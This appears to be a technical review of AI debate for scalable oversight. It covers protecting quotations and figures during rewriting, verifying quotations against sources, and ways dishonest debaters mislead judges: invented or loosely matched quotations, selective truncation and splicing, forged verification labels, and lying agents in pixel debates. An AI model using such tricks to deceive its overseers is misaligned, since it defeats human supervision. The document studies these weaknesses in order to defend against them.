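Regular expressions work well on text with a rigid form. In Beskorovainyi's synthetic documents, some of which had numbers written in words or with unusual punctuation, a set of patterns found about 91% of the identification numbers but none of the names, addresses or organisations. Patterns also miss some citations, since one that matches "Ortiz (2021, p. 14)" won't match "Ortiz's data" two sentences later. Beskorovainyi's software avoids this by masking every mention of a name once it has found one in the document. This works for surnames but not for symbols, since "a" can be a variable in one sentence and an article in the next. SEATauBench accordingly protects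 some values everywhere and others only in certain contexts.

A detector can also find the right span but cut it in the wrong place. In a sample from the PDF translator described in *BabelDOC* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the placeholder `{v1}` stands for both a citation marker and the comma after it. If a rewriter moved that citation to the end of a sentence, the comma would move with it.

A debater knows best which words are a quotation and which letters are symbols, but it is rewarded for winning and so might tag ordinary prose as protected. It therefore makes sense to accept the debater's tags only when a parser or pattern match confirms them. When the program itself guesses which spans to protect, missing a figure is usually worse than protecting one unnecessarily. The judge can see a leftover "100%" in "100% certain", but a measurement changed by the rewriter looks like any other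 number.

### Four ways to lock a span

Opaque placeholders hide the span completely, and their exact spelling matters. Hoy and colleagues began with masks of the form `_1_`, but when two were adjacent, as in `_1__2_`, the translation sometimes lost one of the middle underscores. They switched to a mask that starts and ends with different characters and contains no words, because a translator might translate them.

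The drawback of placeholders is that they hide the protected text from the rewriter. DeepL, a translation company, warns developers that its engine can't determine whether a placeholder stands for a name, a colour or a number, and that this may lower translation quality. The developers of translate5, a translation tool, compare a sentence with placeholders to a cloze text, an exercise in which pupils guess the missing words.

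To fix this, they propose putting a pair of tags around the span and leaving its text visible. When the sentence comes back, the software replaces whatever is between the tags with the stored original, so a copying error inside the tags does no harm. They foresee that the model may lose or separate the tags, or put too much text between them. The second error could change a claim in a debate. If "about `<f>`41.0 ms`</f>`" came back as "`<f>`about 41.0 ms`</f>`", the software would replace everything between the tags with "41.0 ms", deleting "about".

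Tags around visible text may also be harder for models to keep. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a pilot in which TranslateGemma, a translation model, preserved ordinary placeholders in all nine test sentences but lost the delimiters around visible values, as in `[GIVEN_NAME_1][Kevin]`. Nine sentences are very little evidence, and the model accepts only translation tasks, so nobody could instruct it to keep the delimiters.

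Constrained decoding leaves the copying to the model but steers its choice of tokens. CopyGen, the add-on that Zhang and colleagues trained, makes three decisions:

- When to copy. It measures how many of the latest output tokens also appear as a continuous run in the source. If the run is long enough, a small classifier decides whether to start copying.
- How far to copy. It proposes a number of source tokens to copy next.
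- When to stop. It checks the proposed tokens one by one, adjusts the model's preference for each, and keeps everything before the first token that fails.

For Qwen3-8B on scientific passages, the median proposal was 197 tokens long and the median accepted copy was 140. Averaged over three small models and all four copying tasks, exact matches rose from 51.9% to 70.3%, and from 91.3% to 95.2% for fine-tuned versions of the same models. Simple rules did worse than no intervention. Always copying the longest matching continuation gave 26.3% exact matches, because this rule doesn't identify where the requested passage starts or stops.

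This improves copying, but 95.2% is still too low for a debate with dozens of spans. CopyGen also needs the model's logits, which rules out many commercial models. It might work badly in restyling too, because much of the output legitimately resembles the source, and a classifier trained on requests to copy could start copying the debater's prose as well.

In segment editing, the software cuts the turn at each protected span and accepts changes only to the pieces in between, so the rewriter can't lose, duplicate or reorder a span. Translators avoid this method because the pieces make little sense alone. Ohri and Schmah (2020), in *Machine Translation of Mathematical Text*, give the example of a sentence that would be split into "Let", "have mean", "and variance" and so on. They replace each formula with a token such as MATH1X to keep the sentence whole.

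That objection is weaker for restyling. The rewriter stays in one language, so the spans can usually keep their order, and it can read the whole turn even if it may edit only the pieces. Removing "a staggering" from the example changes only one piece. However, the sentences keep much of the debater's structure, and therefore some of the style. The software must also refuse any other kind of edit, because when Laban and colleagues gave models editing tools, the models often wrote out whole files anyway.

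Placeholders look like the best general choice, with the table of spans also given to the rewriter to read. Privacy software can't share that table because it has to keep the values secret from the model, but a debate has no such secret. The rewriter must still write {QUOTE-1} in the text. If it types the quotation instead, step 5 fails. If it adds a figure of its own, such as the difference between two others, step 7 catches it. Segment editing is better for a sentence crowded with figures, where the meaning depends mostly on the order of the numbers.

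### What the translation experiments found

Hanneman and Dinu ran the most direct comparison of three ways to carry formatting tags through a translation: keeping the raw tags, replacing them with placeholders, and stripping them out before translation and reinserting them afterwards by matching words between the two languages. They translated from English into three languages, then counted flagrant errors, such as dropped, damaged or badly nested tags, in 2,525 lines of European Union documents. The ranges in the table cover five versions of each system, trained on different amounts of tagged text. An annotator also judged whether one version of each system put the tags in the right place.

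| Language and measure | Strip and reinsert | Placeholders | Raw tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, flagrant errors | 0 | 10–15 | 187–517 |
| French, flagrant errors | 0 | 9–20 | 60–973 |
| Hungarian, flagrant errors | 0 | 9–26 | 648–711 |
| German, well placed: few tags / many tags | 97.3% / 87.3% | 98.6% / 84.2% | 98.4% / 83.6% |
| French, well placed: few tags / many tags | 92.9% / 77.7% | 97.0% / 78.7% | 96.1% / 80.8% |
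| Hungarian, well placed: few tags / many tags | 93.8% / 77.9% | 96.9% / 70.9% | 96.1% / 33.0% |

Placeholders and reinsertion had low error counts partly because software put the tags back, so the tags could hardly go missing. The placement scores are more informative. When a line had few tags, placeholders did best in all three languages. When it had many, the German placeholder system still dropped or damaged none, but the annotator judged 15.8% of the tags wrongly placed. Such errors would be more serious in a debate argument, where a misplaced figure would give the judge false evidence, than in formatting, where a misplaced tag puts the wrong word in italics.

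Those were translation models from 2020, and language models now preserve tags much better when told to. Jon and Bojar (2026), in *CzechDocs*, had GPT-4.1-nano translate web pages about life in Czechia. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted the tags as part of the text. A plain request to translate scored 25.4, an instruction to keep the markup scored 87.8, and stripping and reinserting the tags scored 89.0. Adding the rest of the document as context lowered the score for the markup instruction to 79.5.

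With the tags ignored, the wording scored 55.4 under the explicit instruction and 50.4 after reinsertion. Similar plain-text translation scored 55.7 before the tags were reinserted, so reinsertion probably disturbed the text, perhaps the spacing. Anyone building a program to restore protected spans in debates should check the words around each span as well as the span itself.

*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that prompted models handle simple tags within sentences fairly well but do worse on fully structured documents. A debate turn is closer to the simple case.

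Several recent systems translate whole scientific papers with the formulas masked by placeholders. Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on 100 papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and 97% of the Chinese translations compiled, compared with 90% of the Korean and 85% of the Japanese. With GPT-4o as the translator, adding the parser that inserts the placeholders raised an automatic quality score from 67.2 to 74.5, but raised GPT-4o's grade for the translations only from 8.58 to 8.89 out of ten. The parser also divides the paper into units, so the placeholders may not account for all of the improvement.

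Compiling is a weak test because a paper with two formulas swapped still compiles. When people inspected the layout of the 20 mathematics papers in Chinese, they rated 14 as perfect and three as severely damaged. A rival system had nine perfect papers and five severely damaged ones.

Masking didn't always beat an unaided language model. Hoy and colleagues tested both on 12 short, deliberately awkward pieces of LaTeX. Their masked system and GPT-4o without masking each translated nine correctly from German to English. GPT-4o broke two by translating the names of commands or environments. The masked system broke one, the `longtable`, and misplaced formatting in two others. For a rewriter, control is therefore a stronger reason to lock spans than average accuracy. Software can detect a missing locked span with certainty, but someone has to notice if an unlocked model changes a symbol.

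### Intact spans attached to the wrong claim

A placeholder that hides its content can lead to an ungrammatical sentence even when the rewriter leaves it intact. Hoy and colleagues masked the formula in a German instruction to check whether A = B. The German sentence ends with the verb "ist", and because the mask hid the equals sign, the translator added a second verb and produced "Check whether A = B is." In the web service turn, {QUOTE-1} begins with a verb, "may add latency". A rewriter that treated it as a noun might write "the release notes mention {QUOTE-1} as an effect of the new check", which is ungrammatical once the quotation is restored. Letting the rewriter read the table of spans should prevent most such errors.

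It won't prevent errors in the surrounding words, which the rewriter is supposed to change. Suppose the opponent in the same debate replies:

> Before the update, the mean was about 40.0 ms. The update did not push it above 41.0 ms, even at peak load.

The rewriter merges the sentences, and after restoration the judge reads:

> The mean was 40.0 ms before the update and above 41.0 ms at peak load after it.

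Both placeholders appeared once and in the original order. Both figures match the stored text character for character, and the detector finds no others. Every string check passes, but the claims are different:

| Quantity | Debater's claim | Rewritten claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean before the update | roughly 40.0 ms | exactly 40.0 ms |
| Mean at peak load after it | no more than 41.0 ms | more than 41.0 ms |

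The debater had denied that response times went above 41.0 ms, and the rewrite has the debater admitting it.

Tests of placeholders usually can't detect this kind of error. Beskorovainyi's test counts a value as restored if it appears anywhere in the answer and, as he notes, doesn't check whether it returned to the right place. A model can also preserve structure without preserving meaning. In *How Effective is Synthetic Data and Instruction Fine-tuning for Translation with Markup* (Dabre, Song and colleagues, 2024), the language model BLOOM reproduced the tag structure correctly about 95% of the time without any examples in its prompt, but translated the content poorly. Adding examples improved the translation and hardly affected the tags.

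The easiest protection is to lock the qualifier with the figure, so that the span becomes "about 40.0 ms". This works for phrases such as "about", "at most" and "up to", which are short and add little rhetoric, but not for the negation. The verb separates "did not" from "41.0 ms", and locking everything between them would exempt half the sentence from the house style.

To check negations, a program can use a list of words that reverse or limit a claim, such as "not", "never", "unless", "only" and "at least". It compares which of these words appear in the same clause as each protected span before and after the rewrite. Here it would find that "not" was missing from beside 41.0 ms. It would also raise false alarms, for example when a rewriter correctly changes "did not exceed" to "was at most", so its warnings should prompt a closer check rather than automatic rejection.

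A closer check has to compare the claims in the two versions. A second model can list, as in the table above, which quantity each figure refers to in each version, under which conditions, and whether the figure is exact, approximate, a maximum or a minimum. Another way is to test whether each version follows from the other. The test has to run in both directions because "exactly 40.0 ms" implies "roughly 40.0 ms". If the rewrite dropped "about", testing only whether the original follows from the rewrite would miss the change. Such checks are fallible, and the two models that audited Priest's rewritten complaints seldom flagged the same ones.

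The program could also show each rewritten turn to both debaters before the judge reads it, since both have a reason to check it. The author would quickly object if the rewrite dropped a "not", and the opponent would object if it dropped an "about" and made the author's evidence look more precise. Nobody seems to have tried this. Debaters might object to everything to get their own wording back, so an objection should have to name the word that changed the claim, and a successful one should restore only that word.

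## Checking quotations against the source text

Locking a quotation ensures that the judge reads the words the debater wrote, but it also preserves any quotation the debater invented. A program can check a quotation against the source text. For example, it can search a copy of the release notes for "may add latency under heavy load" and show the judge whether those words appear. Researchers have built such checks into debates since 2023, so the evidence in this section comes from debate as well as translation.

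### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Crowdworkers read a whole text and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. In a typical QuALITY debate, only the debaters can read the text. The judge sees the question, two of the four answers, and whatever the debaters say and quote. This setup imitates a future in which AI systems know things their supervisors don't.

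Khan and colleagues chose science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, because their judges were unlikely to have read them. The stories were about 7,000 tokens long. A question qualified only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and considered it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers with limited time had answered it correctly. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that readers had rated the best distractor.

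*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, along with arguments whose numbered references pointed to short extracts. One argument claimed that Si, a famous space pilot, played down his own status, and a number after the claim pointed to the extract meant to support it. The arguments didn't help judges answer the questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) showed judges only the excerpts that debaters chose to reveal, instead of the full passage. With human debaters, judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04).

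A judge who can't read the story needs another reason to believe that a quotation is real. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker calls excerpts from the story "certified quotes" and explains that they give the debate some ground truth. For debates between models, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a system that labels quotations as verified if they appear in the story and unverified if they don't, even when the mismatch is an innocent mistake. Khan and colleagues built a similar tool, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adapted their judging prompt, changing little about the labels except their names. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the judge also saw only the quoted parts of the story.

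The amount a debater may quote also matters, because quoting the entire story would close the information gap between debater and judge that the experiment depends on. Radhakrishnan set no limit but monitored the total amount quoted during training, ready to penalise a sharp rise, and it stayed roughly constant. Khan and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words, including quotations. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, since a single quotation might settle them.

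### How the quotation tool works

Khan and colleagues' tool follows these steps:

1. The prompt tells the debater to put quote tags around any words taken from the story, as in `<quote>The gate was open</quote>`, and warns that a fact checker will verify them.
2. A program converts the tagged words and the story to lower case and strips the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the resulting string.
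4. If the string is there, the program replaces the quote tags with tags that mean "verified". If not, it uses tags that mean "unverified".
5. The labelled argument joins the transcript, which the debaters see in later rounds and the judge reads before deciding.

Human judges saw verified quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow. The program ignores untagged words in ordinary quotation marks, and these count as unverified under the prompt for model judges.

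A quotation still matches if it has a missing comma or a stray capital, but not if it has a wrong word. On the project's GitHub page, tqzhong (2024), in *about &lt;u_quote&gt;&lt;/u_quote&gt;*, asked whether a debater would be disadvantaged by a quotation with the right meaning but slightly wrong wording. One of the tool's authors replied that this happens and affects the verdict. The team accepted it because stronger debaters should learn to quote accurately.

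To make debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had them write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model acting as judge rated most convincing. A tool first labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, which put versions with unverified quotations at a disadvantage. With this selection, debaters used more verified quotations on average, whichever model they were based on. Weaker debaters were more likely to use fake quotations, defined as quotations of more than seven words with no similarity to any passage in the story.

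This defence of strict matching works when the debater is responsible for every word. Once a rewriter has edited the text, a wrong word may be the rewriter's fault, and the debater learns nothing from being penalised for it.

### What quotations add for the judge

With the tool, model judges reached the 76% accuracy reported earlier. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judge, scored 92.5% when it could read the story. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judging without help and judging with the story.

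Khan and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from quotations. They ran debates and consultancies in three versions, in which GPT-4-Turbo could only quote, only argue, or do both. The judge, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate with quotations alone, well ahead of its accuracy with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. According to the researchers, a debater defending the wrong answer can lie in its own words but can quote only what is in the story. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said that they relied mostly on quotations.

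This is good evidence for leaving quotations unchanged, since they seem to contain most of the useful information. It is weaker evidence for restyling everything else, because the researchers attribute the arguments' harm to the lies in them, and a neutral rewriter would keep those lies while simplifying the wording.

This doesn't mean debaters should only quote. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make debates easier for people to read. QuALITY also suits quotations unusually well, because the answer to every question is somewhere in the story. The release notes in the web service debate don't contain the answer to whether the team should keep the update. A debater can also mislead with genuine quotations by choosing them badly or dishonestly.

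The accuracy gains also depend on the judge not knowing the text. Elasky and Nakasako note that debate's advantage disappears when the judge can read everything. Before turning to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried ten standard benchmarks where the judge knew as much as the debaters, and debate beat a single model on only one. Checking quotations is still useful when the judge has all the documents, because a program can search a thousand pages faster than the judge can, but it is unlikely to produce gains as large as those on QuALITY.

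### Getting the judge to act on the labels

A label helps only if the judge uses it, and at first Khan and colleagues' model judges didn't. The researchers tested this by altering finished debates on 150 questions. They either removed the quote tags from one side's arguments or relabelled that side's verified quotations as unverified, without changing the words. Sometimes they altered the side defending the correct answer and sometimes the other side. With an early version of the judging prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whatever they changed, because the judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones.

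The researchers then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more explicitly, tell the judge to consider whether verified quotations gave it reason to trust each argument, and end with a reminder not to trust the rest. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the correct side's were.

That second result is a warning for anyone who adds a rewriter, because a wrong label can decide the debate once the judge takes labels seriously. The more closely the judge follows its instructions, the more accurate the labels have to be. An honest debater may well lose if a quotation loses its verified label because the rewriter miscopied it. A misquotation that is wrongly labelled as verified may well win the debate for a dishonest debater.

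Instructions don't work perfectly either, since Khan and colleagues list belief in unverified quotations among their model judges' biases, even when the prompt warns against it. It would be safer for the program to withhold a quotation that fails the check and print a short notice in its place, such as "quotation not found in the release notes", so that the quotation can't sway the judge. Nobody seems to have compared withholding with labelling, but the experiment would be easy because it only requires changing existing transcripts.

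The notice should show whether the program searched the source and didn't find the quotation, or had no source to search. A QuALITY debate has one source, and the program has all of it. In the web service debate, the program might have the release notes but not Ortiz (2021). It couldn't check a quotation from Ortiz, but that wouldn't be evidence that the debater invented it. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their approach would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

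### Quotations that pass but shouldn't

Lower-casing and stripping punctuation are meant to forgive harmless slips, but they also forgive some harmful ones. Suppose a story contains this passage (invented, like the quotations from it below):

> The captain, said the mate, was drunk. The ship was unable to land and drifted 1.5 miles past the beacon. "You think he lied?" asked Vance.

A debater could get all of the following past a loose matching rule:

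| Quotation | Words in the story | Why it passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The captain said the mate was drunk" | "The captain, said the mate, was drunk" | Without the commas, the two are identical. |
| "You think he lied." | "You think he lied?" | Without the final mark, a question looks like a statement. |
| "15 miles past the beacon" | "1.5 miles past the beacon" | Without the decimal point, 1.5 becomes 15. |
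| "able to land" | "unable to land" | The search finds "able" inside "unable". |

The first two would pass any rule that strips commas and question marks. The third passes only if the program counts a decimal point as punctuation, and the fourth only if it ignores where words begin and end. The Python package llmp does both. Its matching function deletes all the common punctuation marks and the words "a", "an" and "the", then accepts a match if either string contains the other. That may be good enough for scoring a model's short answers, but it would be a poor way to check evidence.

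Such errors probably did little damage in debates about old science fiction, where few questions depend on a decimal point. They can do more in technical debates, where deleting punctuation turns "40.0 ms" into "400 ms" and makes `n >= limit` and `n < limit` identical, because many programs count `<`, `>` and `=` as punctuation.

Lower-casing can also let a debater add emphasis to a quotation. If the tool puts its label around the debater's version of the words, a debater can write "MAY ADD LATENCY UNDER HEAVY LOAD" and the tool will mark it as verified, capitals included. A rule that passes verified quotations through unchanged would then show the judge the capitals, although removing them is one of the rewriter's main jobs.

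A verified label also means very little on a very short quotation such as "he knew", which appears in almost any story. When Khan and colleagues' program shortened an overlong argument, it sometimes cut a quotation in the middle, then closed the tags so that the tool could still check the remaining part. The program added a marker to show that it had shortened the argument, but a quotation cut off before a qualifier such as "under heavy load" would still match the source and be labelled verified, so dropping the whole quotation would be safer.

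The opponent can read the story and may point out any of these tricks. But the judge then has to weigh the opponent's claim against a label it was prompted to trust, so a loose check can be worse than no check.

### A stricter rule

A better rule forgives differences in typography and nothing else:

1. Convert curly and straight quotation marks to one form, and line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space. Don't delete anything else.
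2. Divide the quotation and the source into units. A word is one unit, including any hyphen or apostrophe. A number is one unit, including its sign, decimal point and percent sign. Every other punctuation mark is a unit of its own.
3. Accept the quotation only if its units appear in the source in the same order, with nothing between them.
4. Allow the first letter to change between capital and lower case, and allow a full stop or comma at the end to come or go.
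5. If the words come from a question, require the quotation to continue to the question mark.
6. Record where the words were found, and show the judge the source's own characters instead of the debater's.

Let the quotation have units q₁ to qₘ and the source have units s₁ to sₙ. Apart from the exceptions in step 4, the quotation passes if there is an offset i such that qⱼ = sᵢ₊ⱼ for every j from 1 to m.

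All four quotations in the table now fail. The first is missing its commas, the second turns a question into a statement, the third has a different number, and the fourth fails because "able" and "unable" are different units. Step 2 is needed because ordinary word boundaries aren't enough. Most search tools treat the point in "1.5" as a boundary, so they would find "5 miles past the beacon" in the story. They would also find "hostile" in "non-hostile".

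Step 6 removes the capitals and any bold type that the debater added. It also lets the program report where the quotation occurs, which helps when the same words appear several times in the source. The program can use that position to show the judge the full sentence around a short quotation. This matters because no matching rule can detect an unfair selection. If the story had said "not able to land", the quotation "able to land" would pass all six steps, since every word is genuine.

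The exceptions in step 4 follow ordinary publishing practice. *The Chicago Manual of Style* and the *Publication Manual* of the American Psychological Association both let writers change the case of a quotation's first letter, adjust the punctuation at its end, and turn double quotation marks inside it into single ones, all without marking the change. Writers normally have to mark other changes, using an ellipsis for omitted words, square brackets for added ones, and a note such as "emphasis added" for new italics. Legal writers are stricter and usually put even a changed first letter in brackets.

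Those conventions depend on readers who can look up the original and authors who have a reputation to lose. A judge in a QuALITY debate can't look anything up, and the debaters are rewarded for winning. An ellipsis is particularly risky because the omitted words can include a "not". The simplest policy is to ban ellipses and bracketed additions inside checked quotations. Debaters can still quote two parts of a sentence separately and put any explanation outside the quotation marks.

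A strict rule will reject some honest quotations, so before the judge sees anything, the program should return each failed quotation to the debater with the closest passage from the source and ask for a correction. In some of Khan and colleagues' debates, a second model played a similar part by criticizing each draft and pointing out quotations that didn't match the story. The program itself should correct only typography. If it silently changed "able to land" to "unable to land", the debater's argument would contradict its own evidence, and the judge would blame the debater for the program's wording. If a quotation fails a second time, the program should replace it with the notice.

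### Check, lock, rewrite, restore, check again

The timing of the check matters because a neutral rewriter can change a quotation after it has been verified. Suppose the program checks the web service turn and then sends it, labels included, to a rewriter that may change any word. The program labels "may add latency under heavy load" as verified because the release notes contain those words. The rewriter then changes the words inside the label to "adds latency under heavy load", so the judge reads a false quotation marked as verified.

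Running the check only after the rewrite avoids that error, but it can mark a correct quotation as unverified. The program wouldn't find "adds latency under heavy load" in the release notes, because the rewriter changed the words the debater had quoted correctly. Khan and colleagues' tampering experiment suggests that this could make the debater lose.

A rewriter can also hide an invented quotation by turning it into reported speech. Suppose the debater makes up a line from the release notes, "users will notice severe delays", and the rewriter writes that, according to the release notes, users will notice long delays. Without the quotation marks, a later check has no quoted text to search for, and the judge reads the invention as an ordinary claim with no label.

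The safe order therefore has a check at both ends:

1. Check. The program compares every quotation with its source under the strict rule. It returns failures to the debater for correction, and puts a notice in place of any that fail again.
2. Lock, rewrite and restore. The turn goes through the pass-through procedure described earlier. Each notice gets a placeholder too, and the table of spans stores each quotation's label with its text.
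3. Check again. The program looks for every quotation in the finished turn and compares it with the source once more.

The last step is needed even though software restored the quotations, because the rewriter can also create a quotation by putting quotation marks around a paraphrase. If the debater wrote that the release notes mention a risk of delays, the rewriter might write that they mention "a risk of delays", although the debater never claimed to be quoting. The second check finds that this quotation is neither in the release notes nor in the table from the first check, so the program can attribute the error to the rewriter and ask for a new rewrite without penalising the debater.

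Only the program should be able to issue labels. Debaters see verified labels in the transcript from the second round on, and a language model can easily imitate them. The program should delete any label that a debater or the rewriter writes, then attach its own from the table.

The order matters in training too. If researchers select or reward arguments by how well they persuade a model judge, that judge should read the finished version, after the second check. Otherwise the debater is rewarded for a style that the real judge will never see. This takes more compute, because choosing the best of 16 versions for two debaters over three rounds would require 96 rewrites per debate instead of six.

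### Quotations of the opponent

Debaters quote each other as well as their sources, and inventing an opponent's words is at least as tempting as inventing a source's. A debater who can't answer an opponent's argument can attribute a weaker one to the opponent and refute that instead.

A judge who has the opponent's text can in principle catch a misquotation. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the judge read the solution along with the critique, so it could compare the two. A judge in a QuALITY debate can't look at the source. Even when a judge can compare the texts, a weak one may not, whereas a program would do it every time with very little computation.

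Kenton and colleagues found that adding another round of debate, in which the solution's author replied to the critic, could make up for a weaker judge. An author in that position could disown any invented quotation, but the denial would use up words, and the judge would still have to decide which debater to believe. A label from the program showing whether the quotation matched the source would settle the matter before the reply began.

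Khan and colleagues' tool searches only the story, so it can't verify quotations from the opponent. If a debater quotes the opponent accurately, the tool will still mark the quotation as unverified, and the judge would then distrust it as much as an invented one. The debater therefore needs to be able to name the source in the tag, for example "story" or "opponent, round 1", so that the program searches the right text.

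The subject of the debate also affects the matching rule. Kenton and colleagues' debates were about mathematics, where a critic may quote "x=3" from a solution that contains "x = 3". The program should ignore the spaces, as a canonical form for equations would. It must never ignore the sign, because dropping the minus from "x = −3" changes the value of x.

A neutral rewriter complicates quotation checks because every turn exists in two versions. In the web service debate, the first debater wrote that the update "plainly broke the service", but the judge reads a version without those words. If the opponent quotes them, the quotation is accurate, but the judge won't find it. Quoting them also brings the removed style back into the debate, this time to embarrass the debater who used it. If the opponent quotes the rewritten version instead, the debater can object that the rewriter chose those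 words.

The best solution is probably to make the rewritten turn the official record, but only after its author has had a chance to correct it. Both debaters then read and quote the version that the judge sees, and the program checks their quotations against that version. An author who didn't correct a sentence can't later blame it on the rewriter. The program should also keep the original turn. If the debaters disagree about whether the rewrite changed a claim, the judge should see the disputed sentence in both versions, each clearly labelled.

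## How accurate quotations and citations can still mislead

Even when a program checks every quotation, a debater can still mislead the judge by choosing, cutting and arranging genuine ones.

### Genuine words, false impressions

Suppose the release notes in the web service debate contain this passage, invented like the rest of the example:

> The new check may add latency under heavy load. In our tests, the mean response time rose by 1 ms and no requests failed. The previous version lost data twice last month, so we recommend this update. This update is not for servers that still run version 2. One early tester wrote, "This release is a catastrophe for our customers." We traced the fault to the tester's own network.

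An honest debater arguing against the update could write that the new check "may add latency under heavy load", that the measured rise was 1 ms, and that this is too high a price even though the previous version "lost data twice last month". A dishonest debater has at least five other options, and all of them pass the strict matching rule:

| Method | What the debater writes | What the judge doesn't learn |
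| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The notes warn that the check "may add latency under heavy load". | The rise was 1 ms, and the previous version lost data. |
| Truncation | The notes are blunt: "Do not install this update." | The warning covers only servers on version 2. |
| Splicing | The service "lost data" under "heavy load". | The two phrases come from separate sentences about different versions. |
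| Wrong speaker | The notes call the release "a catastrophe for our customers". | An early tester wrote this, not the developers. |
| Borrowed emotion | An early tester called the release "a catastrophe for our customers". | The developers traced the fault to the tester's own network. |

Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, analyse such quotations as a way of manipulating commitments, the statements a speaker has to stand by. The developers warned about old servers, but the truncated quotation commits them to a warning about every server, which they would reject.

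Even careful readers can mistake whose view a quotation expresses, because people often voice opinions they don't hold. *Familiar Misquotations*, a Fallacy Files web page that traces such errors, describes how the newspaper editor Ben Bradlee was discussing what would happen to a journalist who said "To hell with the news" and took up causes instead. Others later quoted the words as Bradlee's own creed. The same problem affects debates about fiction, where characters lie, joke and guess, so a verified line of dialogue may be false within the story. The matching program records where it found the words, so it could warn the judge when they appear inside quotation marks in the source, though it would still miss irony and reported speech.

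The wording and attribution in the last row of the table are both correct, so the rewriter has to leave "catastrophe" in place. Debaters can probably find such material easily. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared 30 evidence cards, the prepared extracts that American college debaters read aloud, with cards that a GPT-4 model made from the same texts. Language that played up a threat appeared in 37% of the students' cards and 40% of the model's. The study didn't measure how such language affected judges. Older research on journalism suggests that it might matter. According to the review in *The effects of one-sided quotation in extracted quotes on issue perception*, readers often pay more attention to quotations than to statistics, and vivid examples influence them more.

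### Persuasion by true extracts alone

Two early experiments removed the debaters' arguments altogether, so that they could persuade only by choosing what to reveal.

In the first, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&amp;A Models*, assigned each possible answer to an agent. The agent looked for the sentence s in the passage that maximised

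p(i | s, Q, A)

where p is the probability that a judge model gives to the agent's answer i after reading only the sentence s, the question Q and the list of answers A. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge model, and others learned to predict its reaction. The researchers then showed the chosen sentence to people. On 100 questions from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students with four options per question, people chose the agent's answer this often:

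| Agent's answer | With no sentence | With the sentence from the most persuasive agent | With a sentence chosen by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 52.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% | 30.4% |

One accurate sentence roughly doubled the rate at which people picked the wrong answer it was meant to support. Supporting the right answer was still far easier. The agent was about as persuasive as the human annotators, although it had learned only from a model judge.

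In an example from DREAM, a similar collection based on conversations, the same text can support several answers. Two people talk about the next 50 years, and the question is what they are discussing. The correct answer is possible changes in the future, and the other options are computers in the future and people's imagination. They mention a computer that works like a brain, and one speaker calls the predictions "only my personal imagination". For each of the three answers, an agent found a sentence that made the judge model more than 99% confident in that answer.

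When people saw all the competing agents' sentences together, they scored between 65.7% and 73.2% on RACE, depending on the type of agent. They scored 52.5% with no passage and 82.3% with the whole passage, which was over five times as long. Competition therefore undid much of the damage from one-sided selection, but it wasn't clearly better than impartial selection. People scored 69% to 70% with sentences picked for their similarity to the question, with no answer in mind.

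In the second experiment, Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole picture, and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They then took turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting to the judge, an image classifier that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel. After six pixels, the judge chose whichever of the two named digits looked more likely.

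With six random pixels and no debate, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. With debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though a picture counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could win with any mistake by the judge, the honest agent's six-pixel score fell to 74.4%. Debaters with assigned answers can't change their answer, which should help the honest one.

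The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A lying agent could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for instance. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents could reveal only pixels that contained ink. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest agent would have had to show a blank spot where an 8 has a line.

Quotations also can't show that a source leaves something out. If a debater falsely implies that the release notes report a security flaw, the opponent has no sentence to quote in reply and can only deny it. A program can help by searching the notes for "security" and reporting no matches, but this won't settle claims that a source could express in many different words.

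### Why human judges chose wrongly

Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict in their main experiment with human judges. There were 161 among 953 judgements, with an error rate of 22% in consultancies and 12% in debates. Those rates imply roughly 100 failed consultancies and 60 failed debates. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, then labelled the causes. One failure could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%. These were the main ones:

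| Cause | Failed consultancies | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge couldn't extract key evidence from the incorrect consultant | 74% | – |
| The side with the correct answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| The correct debater didn't answer the opponent properly | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly demonstrate the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
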